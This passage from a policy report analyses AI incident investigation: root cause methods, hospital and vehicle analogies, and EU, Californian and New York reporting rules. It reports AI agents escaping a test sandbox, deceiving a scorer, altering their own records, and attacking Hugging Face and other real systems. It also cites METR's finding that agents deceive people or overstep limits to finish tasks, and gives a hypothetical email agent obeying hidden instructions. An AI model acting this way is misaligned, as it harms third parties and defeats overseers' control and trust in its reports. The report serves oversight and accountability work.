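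*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues that the method's name leads hospital investigators to describe a simple chain of events when several causes interacted. Timelines and the five whys make this worse. The World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote the five whys, but *The problem with ‘5 whys’* (Card, 2016) finds that the technique's popularity isn't based on evidence that it works.

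The objection applies only to investigations that look for a single cause, and not all do. The NTSB reported failures in Uber's software, supervision and management as well as the operator's distraction. Kwok, Mah and Pang counted 504 root causes in 214 reports from Hong Kong's public hospitals, an average of 2.4 per report. Leveson's own alternative, CAST, is a different kind of investigation. It uses the same diagram of commands and feedback as STPA, and investigators have applied it to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Mylius points out that a company that had already done an STPA could begin a CAST investigation quickly.

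It is harder to decide where an investigation should stop. Peerally and colleagues describe teams that stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out whatever the organisation can't or won't change. A hospital has little control over the companies that supply its drugs and equipment, so its investigators tend to recommend changes within the hospital instead. A firm that bought its chatbot from a developer is in the same position. Developers have convenient stopping points too, such as the accidental internet access to which Anthropic attributed its models' intrusions.

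Investigators can reduce this problem by listing every condition whose removal would have prevented the incident, along with the evidence for each condition and the organisation that could remove it. Readers can then see which conditions nobody has dealt with. The list still depends on what the investigators were willing to look at, so the method can't make up for a lack of independence.

### Incidents without precedent

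Most recorded AI incidents involve frauds, biased decisions, crashes and false statements. The gravest incidents that researchers worry about may look nothing like these. For example, a capable model that hid its aims until it could achieve them would leave no small failures to learn from. Mylius similarly points out that methods that rely on numbers can fail for events with no historical precedent.

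For such events, hazard analysis and experiments have a clear advantage. Jose and Stastny could measure a model's tendency to blackmail without waiting for a real case, and Mylius's analysis includes a scenario in which an agent persuades the human auditor to approve dangerous code. But both methods depend on somebody imagining the danger first. Incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought of, such as agents leaving notes for one another on a server meant for software packages.

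Past incidents can help to prevent much worse ones only if the two share causes. Safety managers have long assumed that near misses and serious accidents do. People usually trace the idea to Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Even if that ratio were correct, it wouldn't prove that the causes were the same, and preventing falls on a refinery's stairs, for example, may not make an explosion any less likely.

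STPA's definition of a hazard helps to separate the two situations. A hazard leads to a loss only when conditions around it are bad enough, so some near misses involve the same hazard as an accident but under better conditions. When a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, whether it hit anyone depended on where the children were, and the software fault may well have been the same either way. In the refinery, a fall and an explosion are different hazards, and fixing the stairs affects only the risk of a fall.

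Two AI cases fit the first pattern. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the year before the Tempe collision. At OpenAI, agents that couldn't complete their tasks were misusing the package server in May, two months before other agents used the same server to reach Hugging Face. In both cases, the company could have acted on the shared cause before anyone outside it was harmed.

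These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from looking back after something serious happened. Suppose operators use their phones on 10,000 trips and one trip ends in a death. An investigator looking back from such a death will always find earlier phone use, although each trip had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a death. So near misses can share a cause with a serious accident and still be of little use for predicting when one will occur. The shared cause is enough for choosing an intervention, since stopping phone use would prevent both the near misses and the death.

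A fairer test would be to classify the causes of many near misses and many serious accidents by the same scheme and compare the proportions. Researchers can't do this for AI with the public databases, because so few entries include an established cause.

### Known causes and weak fixes

Hospitals provide the best evidence that finding causes may not be enough to reduce harm. Most US hospitals use root cause analysis, and their accrediting body has required it after the most serious events since 1997. Yet the rate of harm to patients had barely changed when *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined what these investigations recommend.

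One paper reviewed 302 root cause analyses from a large teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. The hospital's teams proposed solutions in only 106 of them. The most common solutions were training (20 per cent), changes to a process (19.6 per cent) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2 per cent). The paper gives the total number of solutions as 731 in its abstract and 499 in its main text, and the smaller number fits its stated average of 4.7 per analysis. In one case, surgical staff had left a sponge inside a patient. The team decided that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective, blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. Staff continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years.

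Hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria did little better. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable* graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses between 2010 and 2015. It rated 8 per cent as strong, 44 per cent as medium and 48 per cent as weak. Hospitals don't carry out all of them either. Peerally and colleagues give estimates of between 45 and 70 per cent. If those rates held in Victoria, and for strong recommendations as much as for others, the 227 analyses would have led to

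- 0.08 × 1,137 ≈ 91 strong recommendations
- 0.45 × 91 ≈ 41 to 0.70 × 91 ≈ 64 strong changes in practice

That is one strong change for every four to six investigations.

The grades reflect what safety experts expect to work, not how much harm each change prevented. Kellogg and colleagues had no comparison hospital, so their data can't show whether better solutions would have prevented the sponge incidents, or how many more would have occurred without investigations. Some events may be impossible to eliminate. Peerally and colleagues found few studies of whether the recommended changes worked.

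Their example shows where the process can go wrong. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigation attributed the error to the presence of more than one lens in the operating room and a failed double check. The hospital responded with a protocol on the surgeon's responsibility to choose the right lens, a training programme, better documentation, and a poster about double checks. As described, none of these measures kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, another surgeon in the same hospital picked the wrong lens for another patient.

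The investigators in that case had found a cause that the hospital could have removed, so the failure came after the analysis. In the sponge case, the analysis itself was shallow. Kellogg and colleagues regard "human error" as a trivial finding, because people will always forget things unless someone changes the conditions they work in. "The model made a mistake" is an equally trivial finding about an AI incident.

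Safety engineers rank interventions by how much they rely on someone behaving correctly. The best design removes the hazard, the next best puts a barrier in front of it, and the weakest warns people about it. The ranking applies equally well to the hypothetical email agent that leaked a client list.

| Type of intervention | Wrong lens | Leaked client list |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Allow only the chosen lens into the operating room | Take away the agent's ability to send files outside the firm |
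| Put a barrier in front of it | Scan the lens and stop the operation if it doesn't match the patient's record | Hold outgoing files until a person approves them |
| Warn | Put up a poster about double checks | Tell the agent in its system prompt to ignore commands in emails |

This objection is a good reason to judge an investigation by the changes it leads to. Knowing the cause has value only if it leads to a better choice, as in the example of the company choosing between retraining and restricting permissions. But the objection doesn't justify giving up the search for causes, since a hospital that doesn't know about the second lens can't decide to keep it out. Peerally and colleagues still call root cause analysis promising. They want hospitals to compare causes across many incidents, check whether the changes worked, and make more use of methods that look for hazards in advance.

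Retraining is harder to place in this ranking. A hospital has to train each new employee, and people forget, whereas every copy of a retrained model has the same change. But the models that Dubiński and colleagues retrained could pass ordinary tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original training data. A firm whose agent has leaked a client list should therefore remove permissions the agent doesn't need, even if the developer says retraining has fixed the fault.

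## What reporting laws require about causes

Developers hold most of the evidence about what caused an AI incident and have several reasons not to publish it. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules that require companies to report some incidents. Most of these rules require a company to describe the incident but not its cause. The exception is an EU code of practice, which calls for a root cause analysis.

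### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. A provider is the organisation that puts a system on the market, usually its developer. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

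The European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires a report as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. As in the OECD definition, the causal link is only between the system and the harm, and does not explain why the system failed.

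After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is useful because a counterfactual rerun needs the system as it was. But Article 73 doesn't list what the provider must find out. It also lets the provider send an incomplete first report and sets no deadline for completing it.

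It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter and has no start date of its own, so read literally, it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. In practice, companies will probably not have to report before December 2027.

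General-purpose models that the EU regards as a systemic risk come under Article 55 instead. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out this duty in detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused, but it must still comply with Article 55 in another way.

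A developer that follows the Code sends a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. This report must cover the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The final report must add "a root cause analysis with a description of the model's outputs" that led to the incident. The analysis must also cover the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

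This is by far the most demanding causal requirement in the four sets of rules, but a company could meet it with a shallow answer. For example, the developer of the email agent that leaked a client list could report that a message contained hidden instructions and that the filter missed them. Both statements would be true and fit the Code's wording, but neither explains why the filter was off or why the agent could send files outside the firm. Because the Code focuses on what produced the model's output, an analysis could easily omit company decisions, such as leaving one operator alone in a test car or letting a test continue after an alert.

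The Code doesn't prescribe a method, such as a fault tree or a rerun, or a standard of evidence for the result. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) doesn't fill that gap, because it expressly excludes incidents with general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, the only ones for which the EU calls for a root cause analysis by name. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft in September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for final guidance.

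### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of frontier models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and so, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, does a third law in Illinois. The definition has four categories:

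- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

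A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over US$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it excludes most near misses.

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report to contain the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the same four items. Neither list includes the incident's cause. A developer reporting under the deception category would have to explain what the model did to deceive it, which is at least part of a proximate cause, but would not have to explain the cause any further.

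| | Article 73 | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later | Voluntary means of complying with Article 55 | In force | In force from January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
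| First report | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition |
| Causal information | Link between system and harm; later findings not specified | Chain of events, then a root cause analysis | None | None |
| Recipient | National authority or, for some systems, the AI Office | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
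| Publication of reports | Not required | Not required | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Evidence | No alteration that could affect a later evaluation of causes before telling the authorities | Keep incident documentation for five years | No duty to keep incident logs | No duty to keep incident logs |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

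The only records that the two states require developers to keep are the full versions of safety documents published with redactions, which they must keep for five years. The AI Act is stricter with high-risk systems, since Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. By comparison, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. Those articles are among the postponed duties.

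Reports under both state laws are exempt from public records requests. Researchers will see only an anonymised, aggregated summary, from which officials must remove anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. It could show how many incidents there were, but little about the cause of any one of them. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Until the first summary comes out, outsiders can't tell whether developers have filed any reports.

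California also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The default interval is three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could mention weaknesses that later lead to an incident, but they are about future risks. Arnold and Llerena point out a perverse incentive in duties of this kind. If a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum for them, the company gains by assessing less.

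*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the final version of the Act gives New York's office power to make rules. The office could use that power to add questions about causes to the bare list, but it is not yet clear whether it will.

### The questions on the forms

Two organisations have designed reporting schemes from scratch, without needing a legislature's approval. One is the OECD, whose common reporting framework (2025) has 29 criteria. Its stated aims include helping policymakers identify high-risk systems, assess current and emerging risks, and evaluate AI's impact on people and the planet. Those aims depend more on comparable descriptions of many incidents than on an explanation of each.

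The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a shorter list. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the proposal (Dixon and Frase, 2025) would have reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. It includes near misses but has no separate component for the cause. However, a company that reported the technical data and context thoroughly would provide much of the material needed to find the cause.

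The Code calls for a conclusion, which a regulator can't check without the records behind it. CSET's components would give the regulator some of those records, but somebody would still have to interpret them. Sidhu and colleagues describe the organisational records that an investigator needs besides the logs, such as documented safeguards, changes made after deployment, and the procedure for approving or escalating a decision. In the Hugging Face case, a record of that procedure could help explain why OpenAI's staff let the test go on.

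Arnold and Llerena compiled questions about that attack in July, many of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. They wanted to know how hard the test environment had been to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. All of these questions concern the cause of the attack, but a developer could file a complete report under SB 53 without answering any of them.

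### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither is quoted as saying which words in the law excluded the attack. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and nothing suggests damage close to a billion dollars, so only the definition's deception category could apply.

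| Wording of the fourth category | Reason to think the attack fits | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents set out to deceive OpenAI's scorer, and some altered their own records | Both August reports found little sign that agents tried to deceive people |
| To subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got round OpenAI's network restrictions | They did so through software weaknesses and found credentials, more than by deception |
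| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking of supplied programs | It was still an evaluation, with hacking filters deliberately off |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control | The risk has to be one of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage |

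KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the evaluation clause as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exclusion, because nobody designed the test to make models attack a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". They consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy, and it probably best explains the state's position.

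*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for that same hearing, omits the deception category from its description of reportable incidents. It describes them as incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than US$1 billion in damage. Anyone who relied on that summary would have ruled out the attack without considering deception.

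The definition is circular, which matters more than this one case. To decide whether it has to report, a developer must already know whether its model was deceiving it, which is a question about the cause. Snow gave his answer on 10 August, sixteen days before the two reports with the best evidence on deception came out. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce such information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it before reporting.

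Even a clear duty to report would have added little, because a report to the state would have needed little more than the summary OpenAI gave the public on 21 July, the day after it connected its tests with the attack. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, broadly supports the law but concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself has asked for a stronger law.

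OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI. Article 73 can't be the reason, since the agents weren't a high-risk system on the European market. The more likely basis is Article 55 together with the Code. The EU definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly" and sets no minimum number of casualties. The Code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Its reporting commitment covers the model's entire lifecycle, so a developer can't assume that an incident during testing is exempt.

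OpenAI may not have been legally required to make the notification. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI may have decided that the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, was enough to require notification, or it may have notified the authorities as a precaution. GovAI doesn't give the legal basis. It notes that the EU regime requires neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. If the notification led to a root cause analysis under the Code, other developers have no right to read it.

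### Early notice and late findings

A regulator that requires a report within three days will get it while people can still act on it, and they may be able to act without knowing the cause, as in the Medicare case. Such a short deadline is less suitable for explanations of the cause, because the first explanation is often wrong.

If all four rules had applied to the Hugging Face attack, and the reporting periods had started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the deadlines would have been 23 July for New York, 25 July for the Code, and 4 August for both California and the ordinary reports under Article 73. At that stage OpenAI believed that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. The outside researchers reached their different account only on their third visit, which ended on 16 August. A first report under any of the rules would therefore probably have contained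 the earlier explanation.

In California and New York, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to, so a mistaken explanation can stay on file permanently. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These rules are better for learning about causes, but a complicated incident can stay unresolved for a long time, which delays the final report.

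A company may delete its logs before it explains an incident. A rule that gives the company time to explain therefore works only if the company also has to preserve the evidence from the first day. Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to combining extra time with preservation, but its ban on alterations applies to the AI system and doesn't mention logs.

All of these deadlines start when a company learns of the incident, so none would have shortened the three months in which Anthropic didn't know that its models had broken into real systems. Companies can't rely on automated monitoring to prevent such delays either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

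### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States has required incident reports for one kind of AI system since 2021. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA originally required a first report of a serious crash within one day and an update after ten, but in June 2025 it extended the first deadline to five days.

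NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, which neither state AI law allows. The form covers the place, the weather and lighting, the car's speed and movement before the crash, the injuries, and which kinds of data exist. It has space for a narrative but no field for a root cause. Companies have been able to ask NHTSA to withhold three of the entries most useful for finding a cause: the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla routinely withheld its narratives for years.

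A report of this kind on the Tempe collision would have recorded that the car hit a pedestrian in the dark at about 39 mph with its driving system active. Like a database entry, it would not have narrowed down the causes unless Uber had included an unusually frank narrative, which the company would have had little reason to write on the first day.

A report can leave out a serious part of an incident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in a 2024 settlement with the agency, the company agreed to pay US$1.5 million for the omission.

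The engineering firm Exponent, working for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car had moved again because its software classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over to get out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour. The crash reports could not have led to that repair because they didn't mention that the car had moved again.

The scheme is better at revealing patterns. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo based on 22 reports, from several sources, of cars that had hit objects such as gates and chains or appeared to break traffic rules. The agency then had the legal power to demand more information from the company, and a year later Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars to correct software that could fail to avoid such barriers. SB 53's reporting provisions do not give California's Office of Emergency Services a similar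 power to demand information.

NHTSA's order applies only to crashes, so it didn't require Waymo to report near misses, such as when its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin.

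## Who could investigate incidents and share their causes

A regulator that receives an incident report still needs someone to explain why the incident happened. The explanation could come from the developer's own investigation, outside investigators the developer invites, a public board with legal powers, or confidential reports from people who saw what went wrong.

| Source | Access | Independence | Speed | Coverage | What the public usually sees |
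|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's post-mortem | Everything the company has kept | None | Days to months | Any incident the company notices | What the company chooses |
| Invited investigators | What the agreement allows | Partial, since the company chooses them | Weeks to months | A few serious incidents at willing companies | A report, often with redactions |
| Public board | Whatever it can legally compel | High | Often a year or more | Serious incidents within its remit | A full report with recommendations |
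| Confidential reporting | What the reporter saw, seldom the logs | High if the recipient can't punish anyone | Quick to file, slower to reveal patterns | Many small incidents, but only those people choose to report | Reports without names, and safety warnings |

### Developers' own post-mortems

Microsoft's engineers keep a database of failures in its cloud services, including their causes and repairs. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study the services that run on generative AI, such as the one that sells access to OpenAI's GPT models. Most of the researchers were Microsoft staff or interns.

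The study used hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 for general statistics. To study causes, two researchers classified by hand a much smaller set of severe incidents for which engineers had already written a detailed root cause analysis. Company policy kept them from publishing the number.

| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty processors made a model produce gibberish |
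| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers ran too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | The service accepted a badly formatted training file |
| Customer's use of the service | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overloaded it |
| Operating error | 12.7% | Staff used expired credentials |

Engineers often restored the service without repairing the cause. They changed code in only 7.6 per cent of the incidents, so even if all those changes fixed code bugs, almost two-thirds of the incidents caused by bugs ended some other way. Improvised fixes ended 22.4 per cent of all incidents, and 19.7 per cent ended when the service recovered by itself. These figures cover the first response, and engineers may have corrected the code later. One code change stripped invisible characters from users' requests, because an attacker could use them to hide instructions. Stripping such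 characters is also one of the remedies for the hypothetical email agent that leaked a client list.

Most of these failures are not AI incidents in the OECD's sense. Only 14.5 per cent involved poor answers or a faulty content filter, and the rest were slow or broken services. The study can't show how often Microsoft finds a cause, because the researchers selected incidents with a known one. But it shows that a company can publish the proportions of different causes without exposing any particular customer or failure.

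METR has collected incidents that are closer to the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 incidents METR collected for the report. The list includes near misses because METR counts incidents whether or not they did any harm.

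Only two of the 44 incidents came from the companies' private records, and METR doesn't name the companies that supplied them. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents. Of those 24, Anthropic had published 21 and OpenAI three. Google and Meta had published none, which probably reflects what each company discloses more than how its agents behave. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

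METR scored each incident on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, but neither score is a cause. The closest thing to a cause is a pattern described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), where agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. OpenAI's agents did much the same when they couldn't solve their tasks.

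Anthropic's explanation of its models' intrusions changed considerably within two months. In July, Anthropic called the intrusions closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently thought the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, also attributed the intrusions to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed.

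For that assessment, Anthropic reran the models from points in the original logs, in some cases after changing the evidence in front of them.

| Model | What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the internet was real | Little change, until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead significantly less often |
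| Internal research model | Whether it would stop again | It kept attacking in most reruns |

The results weaken the July explanation most for Mythos 5, which continued even when it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. They also make the internal model's decision to stop, which looked reassuring in July, seem partly due to luck.

Anthropic, which had full access and was willing to publish, then searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. The biased reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they went on. Adding training exercises on alignment reduced it in a separate test, which supports that remedy but does not establish where the biased reasoning came from.

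### Investigators by invitation

Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate the same incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and the two sides can extend it, whereas METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

While preparing for the inquiry in August, Anthropic assembled transcripts for METR and found a set that its first search had missed. The set included the fourth intrusion, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

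As of early November, METR does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry into the intrusions. It published a report on 5 November about the pace of AI development at Anthropic, but this was separate from the inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Publication terms have been disputed. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 15 October Anthropic announced looser terms for six METR employees, who now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices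 without prior approval. Anthropic can still require certain redactions, but METR can object publicly. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need its approval to publish.

A review that METR began under the older terms and published five days later shows the change. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could assess the report's reasoning but not investigate an incident themselves.

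The October terms don't let METR's team see legally privileged information, which could matter a great deal for finding root causes. If lawyers had directed a developer's own investigation, evaluators might have to reconstruct the cause from the raw records, even with access to nearly everything else. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used privilege in this way.

Redactions can also limit what an outside investigator reports, as they did in METR's November report. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but it could not give more detailed estimates because of redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding exactly what was driving the speedup because he considered it commercially sensitive and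 thought it could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An incident inquiry could likewise publish what a model did but redact the explanation of the training behind it.

### A board with legal powers

The NTSB can investigate without being invited. Congress made it independent of the agencies that regulate transport and gave it the power to subpoena evidence. It typically asks the manufacturer, the operator and other organisations with technical knowledge to help gather the facts, but doesn't allow them to send lawyers or insurers. Its own staff then analyse the evidence, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. Nobody has to follow its recommendations, though the Department of Transportation must respond to those it receives.

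US law also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This addresses much of the fear that leads companies to avoid written post-mortems. Victims can still sue and obtain the underlying facts.

Wei and Heim add that the NTSB's investigations have been more collaborative because the agency has no regulatory authority, is open to outside experts and is insulated from politics. Companies also have an incentive to take part, because participants learn what the investigators know.

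The main drawback of an investigation board for AI is how long its investigations could take. The NTSB took twenty months to investigate the Tempe collision, while Anthropic was already testing Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, within months of the intrusions. A board could publish preliminary findings and urgent recommendations, as the NTSB sometimes does. It could also order the developer to preserve the model, so that investigators could rerun the incident after the developer had stopped offering that model.

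The Cyber Safety Review Board, established within the Department of Homeland Security by a 2021 executive order, investigated serious computer intrusions in the United States. Its subject seems closer to AI incidents than the NTSB's, but it was a much weaker body. Its members had other jobs in government and industry, and it couldn't compel companies to give evidence.

While working on its 2024 review of an attack on Microsoft's email service, the US Cyber Safety Review Board got Microsoft to correct its published account of how the attackers had likely obtained a crucial key. Microsoft did so only after repeated questions from the board, which never established how the attackers got the key. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining intrusions into US telephone companies. To avoid the same outcome, an AI board would need a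 basis in law, full-time investigators and protection from dismissal.

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. It cites transport, where investigative boards find root causes and their findings inform safety measures. Such a federal agency looks unlikely in the near future because the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

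### Confidential reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of mistakes and hazards that might never reach an accident investigator. A pilot, for example, can send a report to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration but doesn't regulate airlines. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions before they remove identifying details. They warn the industry about urgent hazards and add the report to a public database.

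In return, the FAA generally can't use the report against the pilot. If the pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the agency can still record the violation but usually won't impose a penalty. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim report that the system, which began in 1975, has gathered information unavailable elsewhere.

A similar scheme could have helped at OpenAI. The staff who saw agents passing messages through the package server in June could have described the decision to let the test continue, which is the part of the incident least clear from the company's logs. Their reports could have guided an investigation but not replaced one, because they could not have supplied the agents' transcripts.

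Copying the aviation system doesn't guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up its own version, also run by NASA, but only 23 of some 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their employees have almost no unions, and unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so colleagues might recognise the author of an anonymous report.

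### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices. Their examples come from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Choice | Usual design for learning | Usual design for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent the next incident | Hold someone responsible for the last one |
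| Who reports, and to whom | Employees or companies, to a body that can't punish them | Companies, users or the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | The same |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for companies |
| Anonymity | Names withheld from the regulator and the public | Companies named; outside complainants may stay anonymous |
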